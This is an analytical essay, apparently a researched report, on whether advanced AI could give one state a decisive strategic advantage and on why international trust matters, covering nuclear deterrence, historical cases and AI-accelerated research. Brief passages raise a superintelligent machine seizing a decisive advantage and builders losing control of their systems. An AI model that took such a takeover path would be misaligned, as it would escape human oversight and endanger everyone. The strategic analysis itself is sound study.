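# Decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI and the value of international trust

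## Background: AI progress, nuclear deterrence and fear between states

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and stay dominant. Some analysts think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give one state such an advantage. If rival governments come to believe this, they may attack the leading state, sabotage it or race recklessly while they still can. The leading state therefore benefits if its rivals trust it not to abuse its position.

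Suppose companies in one nuclear-armed state, A, seem about to build AI far beyond anything that another, B, has. A's government says it means no harm, and it may well be sincere. But B's leaders cannot see inside A's laboratories, do not know who will govern A in five years, and suspect that B will be unable to resist whatever A wants once the new systems are running. B could trust A, or it could spend heavily on its own programme and cut back on safety to catch up. It could steal the work, sabotage the data centres, or threaten war while A still has reason to fear it. It could also ask for terms, such as inspections or a share in the results. Much depends on whether B believes A, and the debate is about how much A gains from being believed and what, if anything, it could do to earn that trust.

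### Powerful AI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Powerful AI means AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Much of the literature uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly the same thing, but definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that a system do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection of papers, leaves the definition to each contributor.

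Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above fieldmice. (US officials in 2026 also say "super intelligence" when they simply mean AI, which is worth remembering when reading their statements.)

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI. AI research is cognitive work, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. If AI systems take over much of that work, research speeds up and produces better systems, which speed it up again. The loop could also include hardware, if AI helps to design and manufacture the chips it runs on. The industry usually calls this "recursive self-improvement", but companies use the term loosely. According to the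 Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some mean any contribution by AI to the next model, while others mean AI that builds its successor with no human help.

A loop of this kind does not necessarily keep accelerating. New discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, so each round of improvement has to speed up research by enough to outweigh the extra difficulty. Otherwise the gains shrink from round to round, and the loop produces only a burst of faster progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that, on the best data then available, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

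States care about AI that speeds up research because it can make a lead grow. If state A is one year ahead of state B and both advance at the same speed, A stays one year ahead, and B can plan around that. But if A's AI doubles the speed of A's research while B's speed stays the same, after twelve months A is two years ahead, measured at the old pace. If the speed-up keeps growing, the gap widens even faster. This example makes the large assumption that B cannot copy or steal A's methods, but it shows why B's leaders might feel they have to decide early.

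### The pace of progress in 2026

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can finish alone, based on how long the task would take a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found that the newer Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic also reported that the time for this task length to double had fallen from about seven months to about four.

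A second set of figures bears more directly on the intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based these figures on its own reading of its internal work records.

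All this help does not necessarily make the models improve faster, and Anthropic's claims about it were at first modest. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less sure, giving a central estimate just under two and conceding that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

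METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was also very uncertain about that share, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

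METR's estimate is the best public evidence on the question, and it replaces the company's summer wording. It does not establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the models' abilities, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. A doubling is also compatible with Naam's view that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. However, METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within twelve months, which counts against his view, though its researchers changed their minds about this during the work. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, while Anthropic's staff described "signs of life", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown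 Calls* (2026) reports.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive remain far apart. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway progress, had by November 2026 moved their most likely date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, mainly because of METR's finding. The two groups were forecasting different things, and the survey is old by the field's standards, but a government will find respectable forecasts to support almost any planning date.

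For state B, the circumstances of METR's assessment matter as much as its result. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal meant that METR, an invited evaluator on good terms with the company, could give the public its conclusion without most of the evidence for it. A foreign government that suspects the worst has less evidence than METR had.

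### Why a promise may not be enough

Courts can enforce contracts within a country, but no authority stands above states to enforce agreements between them. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy. If state A breaks a promise to state B, only B and its allies can punish it, and they could not do so if A had a decisive strategic advantage.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe, even if nobody wants a war. Suppose state A enlarges its army out of fear. State B cannot read A's motives, so it enlarges its own army, which A's generals take as proof that they were right to worry. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states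 cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observe that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so a rival could tell them apart only by prying into military and economic secrets. A data centre could be used to develop medicines in the morning and plan cyberattacks in the afternoon, with no difference visible from outside. Rendall and colleagues add that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that the available tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them is ahead. Analysts agree less on whether AI will favour attackers. Some expect that it will, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons.

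Fear of this sort can lead to two kinds of attack that people often confuse. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes its enemy is about to strike. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel hit Egypt's airfields as Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about how near an Egyptian attack was. In a preventive war, a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to attack. Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor still under construction, in June 1981 was a single raid with the same logic. B's worry about A is preventive, because A is developing software rather than preparing a strike, and B fears the position it would be in a few years later.

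A could try to calm B by promising restraint, meaning a policy of not threatening its rivals' survival even if it gains the power to do so. This runs into the commitment problem, in which a promise fails to reassure because its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break it. In a civil war, for example, a government may offer rebels an amnesty if they hand in their weapons. The offer may be sincere, but both sides already know that once the rebels have disarmed, the government can easily arrest their leaders. The rebels may therefore fight on, even though a kept promise would have left everyone better off. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats this problem as one of the main reasons why states may fight even when both would lose by it.

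The rebels would face this difficulty even if they liked the minister who made the offer, since ministers leave office. B's leaders face the same problem on a larger scale, because they have to judge A's present intentions and also guess the intentions of whoever runs A once the AI works.

### Second-strike capability

Nuclear-armed rivals have lived with these fears for decades without much trust between them. They have relied instead on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A state gets this capability by making some of its weapons very hard to find or destroy, typically by putting missiles on submarines that hide at sea or on trucks that keep moving. An attacker that cannot destroy nearly all of these weapons must expect to lose cities in return. B then does not need to believe that A is kind, as long as A's leaders do not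 want their own country destroyed.

Some analysts fear that AI could take this protection away. A sufficiently capable system might track the submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, thinks neither is likely, because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering a weapon. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. If B's leaders expect to lose their deterrent, they may act on that expectation even if engineers would have told them it was wrong.

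### Who is involved

The United States and China dominate AI development. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China about 15%. By these measures A is more likely to be the United States, and most of the English-language literature is written with that case in mind.

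It is less clear than the rhetoric suggests whether the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" However, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and they warn that American policy could provoke one. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have an ongoing dispute over Taiwan, where manufacturers make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

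Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is built mostly by private companies. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation, and compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The companies understand their systems better than the officials who would regulate them, and they do not always do what the government wants. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. So the "leading developer" in this debate, the state nearest to powerful AI, is a government together with companies it only partly controls. A rival therefore has reason to ask whether the government's promises bind the companies.

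Other countries would have to accept the outcome. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to secure part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, and to gain from using AI widely even if they do not invent it. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but no company at the AI frontier, so it would have reason to fear a technology that weakened deterrence. Segal writes that the middle powers would never catch up if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly.

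## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

If a rival held a decisive strategic advantage, a country could run its own affairs only for as long as the rival let it. A lead in AI does not necessarily give the rival that much power, even if the country cannot catch up. Writers disagree about how much superiority a decisive strategic advantage takes, how long it has to last and who might hold it. Their different definitions explain some of the disagreement over whether AI could produce one.

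### Bostrom's definition and a later one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether one project to build a superintelligent machine could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. He defines it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough for the project to achieve "complete world domination" (p. 78). According to Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought a project would reach this position if the gap between its abilities and everyone else's grew wide enough. Faster progress would widen the gap, and ideas leaking to competitors would narrow it.

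The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older than the term. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces it partly to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and partly to American strategists of the early Cold War, who argued over what to do while only their side had a usable nuclear arsenal.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, gives a more recent definition. Under it, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get the outcomes it wants "across all levers of power" and can stay in that position indefinitely. The wording comes from an unpublished manuscript by Coates, who doubts that powerful AI would give any state such an advantage.

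Bostrom's definition requires the holder of a decisive strategic advantage to be able to take over the world, whereas Patell and Guest's requires only that it be able to get its way. It must be able to do so by military, economic and every other means, but it could leave foreign governments in office and still win every dispute with them. The two definitions are closer than they look, because a state that could win every dispute could also win one about who governs.

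They differ more over duration. Bostrom's wording does not specify one, but he expects the holder to make its position permanent by setting up an order that nobody can overturn. Patell and Guest include permanence in the definition itself. This test is stricter but hard to apply, because nobody can observe whether an advantage will last "indefinitely". They do not quite stick to it when they later discuss rivals who expect an American decisive strategic advantage to be temporary, since a temporary advantage would not meet their definition. The distinction may matter little to a rival, though, because it could permanently lose its independence during a five-year lead.

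The assumed holder of the advantage has also changed. Bostrom's project might belong to a government or a company, but he thought a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a human group to use the advantage. Patell and Guest write about a state. A machine's restraint depends on how people built it, while a state's depends on its laws, elections and changes in officials. The rest of the trust debate is mostly about these political factors.

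Other writers use different phrases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's notion. But Amodei's phrase seems weaker, because the United States already has robust military superiority over most countries.

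Pimpale proposes a larger change. Under his definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. His example is a germ that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it, but a democracy never would, so he would not count it as an advantage for the democracy. This definition makes sense for ranking threats, but it does not suit the question of trust, because B wants to know whether A would use its power. If the definition included will, a state that was certain to hold back could not have the advantage, so its behavior could not be called restraint.

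### What it is not

The winner might set up what Bostrom calls a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise stayed out of sight. A singleton could also form without conquest if every society came to share the same basic values. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could leave others alone instead of founding a singleton, and states could found one by treaty even if none of them had ever been able to dominate the rest.

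Hegemony is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. A hegemon is the strongest state and sets many of the international rules, but others can refuse to go along. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and, in his view, failed all three times. In Iraq, however, it did remove the government it set out to remove. His other example is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose Stone Age inhabitants have met outsiders with violence. He takes it to show that even a vast technological gap may not let the stronger side impose its will by morally acceptable means. But India could easily occupy the island and chooses not to, so the example is better evidence that a strong state can show restraint than that domination is hard.

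A technical lead is not enough either. Grace notes that the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead is decisive only if its holder can use it to gain control before others catch up, or to stop them from catching up.

Being able to destroy a country is also different from being able to rule it. Russia could already destroy most large American cities, but it cannot set American taxes. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

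For the same reason, a first strike that mostly works does not qualify. If B has 400 nuclear warheads and A destroys 95% of them, B has 20 left. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two security analysts argue that few leaders would gamble on such a strike without complete certainty, and that AI cannot give them that certainty. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly requires the attacker to disable all other states' arsenals at once and suffer no unacceptable damage in return. How much damage is "unacceptable" depends on who is deciding. A dictator who cares little for his own cities would need a less effective weapon than an elected president, so two states with identical technology might not have the same advantage.

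Whether A has a decisive strategic advantage also depends on its rivals. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. One reader of Grace's guide offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, and others replied that much of the Spanish success was due to epidemics and local allies. In 1521, the year Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital, the Chinese navy beat a Portuguese squadron off the coast of Guangdong, although the Portuguese had weapons broadly similar to his. Judging whether A has a decisive strategic advantage therefore requires knowing what B has and what B could build in time, as well as what A's systems can do. Since the definition covers all rivals, A must be able to overcome even the one that is hardest to subdue.

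### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The usual historical test case is the period between the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's retelling of Bostrom's chapter, describes how the United States might have used this monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government, by building up its arsenal and then threatening or carrying out a first strike on the Soviet nuclear programme. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, also thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and "didn't push it", though he asks to hear from someone who knows the history better.

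History offers less support for this view. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945 and about 300 in 1950. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, warned that destroying a country's industry would not affect the outcome of a war. American planners often lacked air bases within reach of their targets, and for most of the period they expected the Soviet army to drive them back to the Pyrenees. Their air plan eventually called for as many as 292 atomic bombs, which they thought would kill about 2.7 million people. One of Grace's readers doubted that even heavy bombing would have broken the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

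The Soviet Union also did not act as if it had lost. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. In April 1950, *NSC 68*, a secret policy review by the National Security Council, judged that American atomic forces could deliver a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war", but were not enough by themselves to improve the American position in the Cold War. By then the monopoly had been over for a few months, but the American arsenal was larger than at any time while it lasted. A state that has to fight a long war to get its way does not have a decisive strategic advantage in either sense.

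Even after a victory, the United States would have had to stop Britain, France, China and everyone else from building bombs for decades to keep its position, with inspectors wherever there was uranium. Perhaps a victor could have managed this, since nobody could have refused entry to its inspectors. But the planners could not tell how long they had. They assumed that the Soviet Union would have nuclear weapons by 1952, and it tested one in 1949.

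The United States did not try, although some prominent people wanted it to. The mathematician John von Neumann argued for preventive war, and at times so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. To explain why the country held back, Dialogue Review, following Bostrom, stresses the human and moral toll of bombing some twenty Soviet cities and the risk that the public would not have accepted it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give ethical, political and normative reasons. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed atomic energy to an international agency, but the Soviet Union refused.

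These reasons were probably real, but we cannot tell from this case how much they mattered. The United States expected to lose most of Western Europe in the first weeks of a war, so it also had a selfish motive for avoiding one. Its restraint during the monopoly therefore does not prove that a democracy can be trusted with overwhelming power. The United States avoided a risky war that would have killed many people, whereas a future leading state might have better odds of winning and expect far fewer deaths.

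### Networks, economies and companies

Suppose next that A's AI can break into any computer network. A could black out B's cities, freeze its banks and cut its generals off from their troops. This might well be decisive if B had no nuclear weapons, but not if B had nuclear missiles that survived and someone who could fire them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that some states have systems designed to launch a retaliatory strike even if their command networks are down. A would have to be sure it could defeat those systems too, and it could not test this without attacking.

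Still, A would gain a great deal. When the interviewer, Rodriguez, asked how far nuclear deterrence prevents coercion, Winter-Levy answered that it "definitely doesn't end the possibility". B's leaders would be very unlikely to destroy both countries over a frozen bank account, so A could press them hard on minor matters, and B would have to decide each time whether the matter was still minor. The phrase "all levers of power" in Patell and Guest's definition excludes this case, because A would hold one very strong lever and B could still respond with another.

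An economy that outgrows all others is harder to classify because its advantage could build without any dramatic event. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a lead in AI could turn into a decisive economic, then industrial and eventually military advantage. As a hypothetical example, suppose one economy starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After ten years, it would have about 77% of world output and could outspend everyone else combined by more than three to one.

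B's missiles would work as well as before, though, so A would not yet have a decisive strategic advantage. A would gain one once its wealth had paid for defences that B's missiles could not get through, or had made B so dependent on A's goods that B could no longer refuse any of A's demands. B might not be able to tell when this had happened. Its bargaining power would shrink a little each year, even though A had attacked nobody and might have broken no promise.

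In the last case, a company or a few people inside it control the systems and the government does not. Grace warns that very capable AI does not by itself make anyone dominant. If a company sells its model to thousands of customers, the copies work for thousands of different users, and nobody can direct them all towards a single end. In a guest contribution to her guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that larger groups usually overtake small ones that have a new technology. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a company with $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump, so the objection is weaker for today's largest companies than it was in 2014.

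A company would also have to overcome its own government, which could use police, courts and the army against it. Christiano thought a state was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing other people's. Pimpale therefore thinks a company would have to act covertly. A secret drone swarm would be useful to a laboratory only until the state discovered it. The plotters would also have reason to fear one another. In its account of why human groups hold back, Dialogue Review explains that people who help seize power can be pushed aside by a smaller group of insiders.

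This makes a company less likely than a state to hold a decisive strategic advantage, at least while its government is paying attention. B still has to ask whether A's promises bind the companies, though Patell and Guest think the distinction between company and government matters less than it seems. The Pentagon already buys AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and foreign governments may assume close ties even where few exist. Patell and Guest cite a study finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

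### Having it, being on course for it and being thought to

Each of these cases raises three questions that people often confuse: whether A has a decisive strategic advantage, whether A will have one if things go on as they are, and whether B believes either. No state has such an advantage today. Any claim that a state is on course for one is a forecast and may be wrong. B's beliefs don't show whether A has an advantage or will get one.

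Any of the three can exist without the others. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Belief in this "missile gap" shaped budgets and an election campaign before satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. A forecast can also influence policy well before there is anything to observe. In 1950 the National Security Council thought the American arsenal was probably sufficient to deter a deliberate Soviet attack for the moment, but warned that a "decisive initial attack" might in time become possible. It used that prospect to argue for strengthening air and civil defence immediately.

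Patell and Guest's model shows why belief matters so much. Let *c* be B's loss from a preventive war, and let *V* be B's larger loss if A gains a decisive strategic advantage and exploits it. If B assigns probability *p* to that outcome, B does better to hold back only while *p* × *V* is at most *c*, which means *p* is at most *c*/*V*. If being dominated would be five times as bad for B as the war, B holds back until *p* passes 20%.

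In their appendix Patell and Guest use *p* for the chance that a well-meaning government turns aggressive once it has the power. Elsewhere they list three things that a rival may doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. One can put these doubts into the same sum. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A will get it if it is, and a 60% chance that A would then exploit it. Multiplied together, these give 15%, and B waits. Now suppose that B's intelligence service reports a breakthrough in one of A's laboratories, and B raises the second figure to 80%. The product is 24%, and war has become the better choice, although nothing about A's intentions has changed. (Real leaders do not calculate like this, and the numbers are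 only for illustration.)

The calculation does not depend on whether A has the advantage or ever will. If the technology turned out to be a dead end, B would still have attacked A in the year it believed otherwise. Much of the argument for trust can therefore be made without settling what AI can do. A's leaders would gain if B's third figure fell from 60% to 30%, even if they were convinced that they could never dominate anyone.

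Whether a decisive strategic advantage is actually possible matters more for how much A would give up by promising never to exploit one. If it is possible, A would be giving up more power than any state has ever had. If it is impossible, A would give up nothing, and might do better to persuade B that no such advantage can exist.

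## Whether AI could give one state such an advantage

The claim that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage combines five smaller ones. One state has to get ahead in AI, and its lead has to grow. It then has to turn the lead into economic or military power, use that power to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and stay on top afterwards. Someone who finds each step likely may still have to doubt the whole. If every step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time. (The number is only for illustration. Splitting a forecast into steps can make almost anything look improbable, and a state might find a route that skips one.)

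*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, calls this claim the "dominance doctrine". It notes that the claim also assumes the builders of a superintelligence will keep control of it. If they lost control, their state would gain nothing by being first.

### The case for a short lead being enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that the United States could fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles without losing the military balance, but he thinks superintelligence is different because it would speed up work on every weapon at once. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during an intelligence explosion,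 because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He writes that the resulting advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and argue from it that rivals would sabotage any such project. According to Amadori and colleagues, the three compare a state that alone had a superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. That comparison is weakened by the fact that epidemics and local allies helped the Spanish. It also assumes that no other state has such a system, which is much of what the argument has to establish.

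Aschenbrenner's lead of a few months matters only if there is an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, that slower progress might be enough. He imagined something like a much faster Industrial Revolution, with many competitors and no sudden jump. A three-year lead meant little in 1400, because weapons were much the same in 1403. But if weapons improved as much in three years as they did between 1910 and 1940, a country three years behind would be fighting tanks and bombers with cavalry.

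Suppose that a useful ability doubles every *d* months, and that B reaches each level *L* months after A. At any moment, A is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as B. With a lag of seven months and a doubling time of four months, A is about 3.4 times as capable. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed at seven, A would be 128 times as capable.

B might not stay seven months behind, however, because its lag depends partly on how long it takes to steal, copy or reinvent A's methods, and B can use AI for that too. If the lag fell to a little under two months while the doubling time fell to one month, A would still be 3.4 times as capable as B, the same as before. Kokotajlo later wrote that a key step in his essay was flawed. Gradual progress could still give A a decisive lead, but A would have to keep B from copying its methods for long enough.

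At present A would struggle to do that. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities by training new models on their outputs. Pimpale adds that researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, which helps to explain why the leading companies are so evenly matched. He expects governments to clamp down on such leaks once AI secrets become a matter of national security, so he thinks it fairly likely that one country will eventually pull ahead.

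METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes compounding more plausible, but it concerns only one company. Chinese developers also use AI to write code and run experiments, so a general speed-up would not show that the gap between the United States and China was widening.

### How large the leads are now

By most estimates the current leads are short. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at seven months and warns that it could easily reverse. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says it has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, but gives no source for either figure. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute cited a gap of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Many of the strongest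 open models are Chinese, so the last two figures also give a rough idea of how far China trails.

These lags are between models, usually measured on tests that developers can run in an afternoon. They can overstate or understate the lag between two countries' military power.

They may understate A's lead, because companies often use a new system internally before they release it. A may also have more chips. If the American share of the world's AI computing is still about five times China's, as it was in May 2025, the United States could run roughly five times as many copies of an identical model. Nobody knows how large an advantage that would be. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether ten times the computing power would let a country make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

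The figures may also overstate A's lead, because soldiers cannot use a model that their own bureaucracy has not approved. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and a model, whereas the Chinese government, to speed up deployment, reviews models before their public release. If A is three months ahead but needs twelve months to approve a system, and B needs only six, B's forces would have a comparable system three months before A's. China also accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which would help it turn designs into equipment.

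China may be trying to build a different kind of AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, concludes that Beijing does not currently pursue AGI as a formal national goal, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). China's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it. Chinese policy puts more weight on robots and other systems that act in the physical world, which some researchers see as an alternative route to general intelligence. If they are right, comparisons of chatbots could miss a Chinese lead.

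### From better AI to more power

Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI arrives. His central conclusion is that having it first would not automatically bring international supremacy, because a state would still have to turn it into growth, political influence and military strength. Il Quotidiano del Sud lists five channels through which he thinks AGI could shift the balance: economic growth and production, influence over what the world reads and believes, new military capabilities, the risk of losing control of the systems, and wider political effects. Losing control could outweigh everything the leading state had gained through the other four.

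Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment about submarines to illustrate how fast the conversion could go. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the United States would still be waiting to deploy the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. Any designers who had expected those submarines to stay hidden for their whole service lives would have been proved wrong before the fleet was complete.

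A tenfold speed-up in thinking would probably not make the whole field ten times faster, because researchers also have to build instruments, take them to sea and wait for results. Pimpale, who is relatively optimistic about what AI could do here, makes the same point using Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If thinking takes 80% of a ten-year programme and AI does it ten times faster, the programme still takes 2.8 years. Even if the thinking took no time, two years of building and testing would remain.

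Enemies would also react to a state's lead in AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that war is so competitive that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy strategic victories, and that people tend to exaggerate the advantage of moving first. Armed forces can also be slow to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends more on how well they absorb it than on the technology itself.

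The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". This is a good reply to the claim that a laboratory could dominate the world on the day it switches on a new model, but it does not rule out a decisive advantage, because a small improvement in capability can make a large difference to the result. Pruet and colleagues describe military plans that contain traps, such as a move that looks attractive until the sixth step, when it proves disastrous. A commander whose AI looks five steps ahead would fall into this trap, but a slightly better AI that looks six steps ahead would reveal it. Missile defence also has something close to a threshold, because a shield that stops 999 missiles in a thousand would lead to a very different war from one that stops nine in ten.

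### How AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in Lawfare that who builds AGI first matters less than whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. Even an enormous economic or conventional military lead can fail to sway a nuclear-armed opponent. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little success in making North Korea do anything it seriously opposes.

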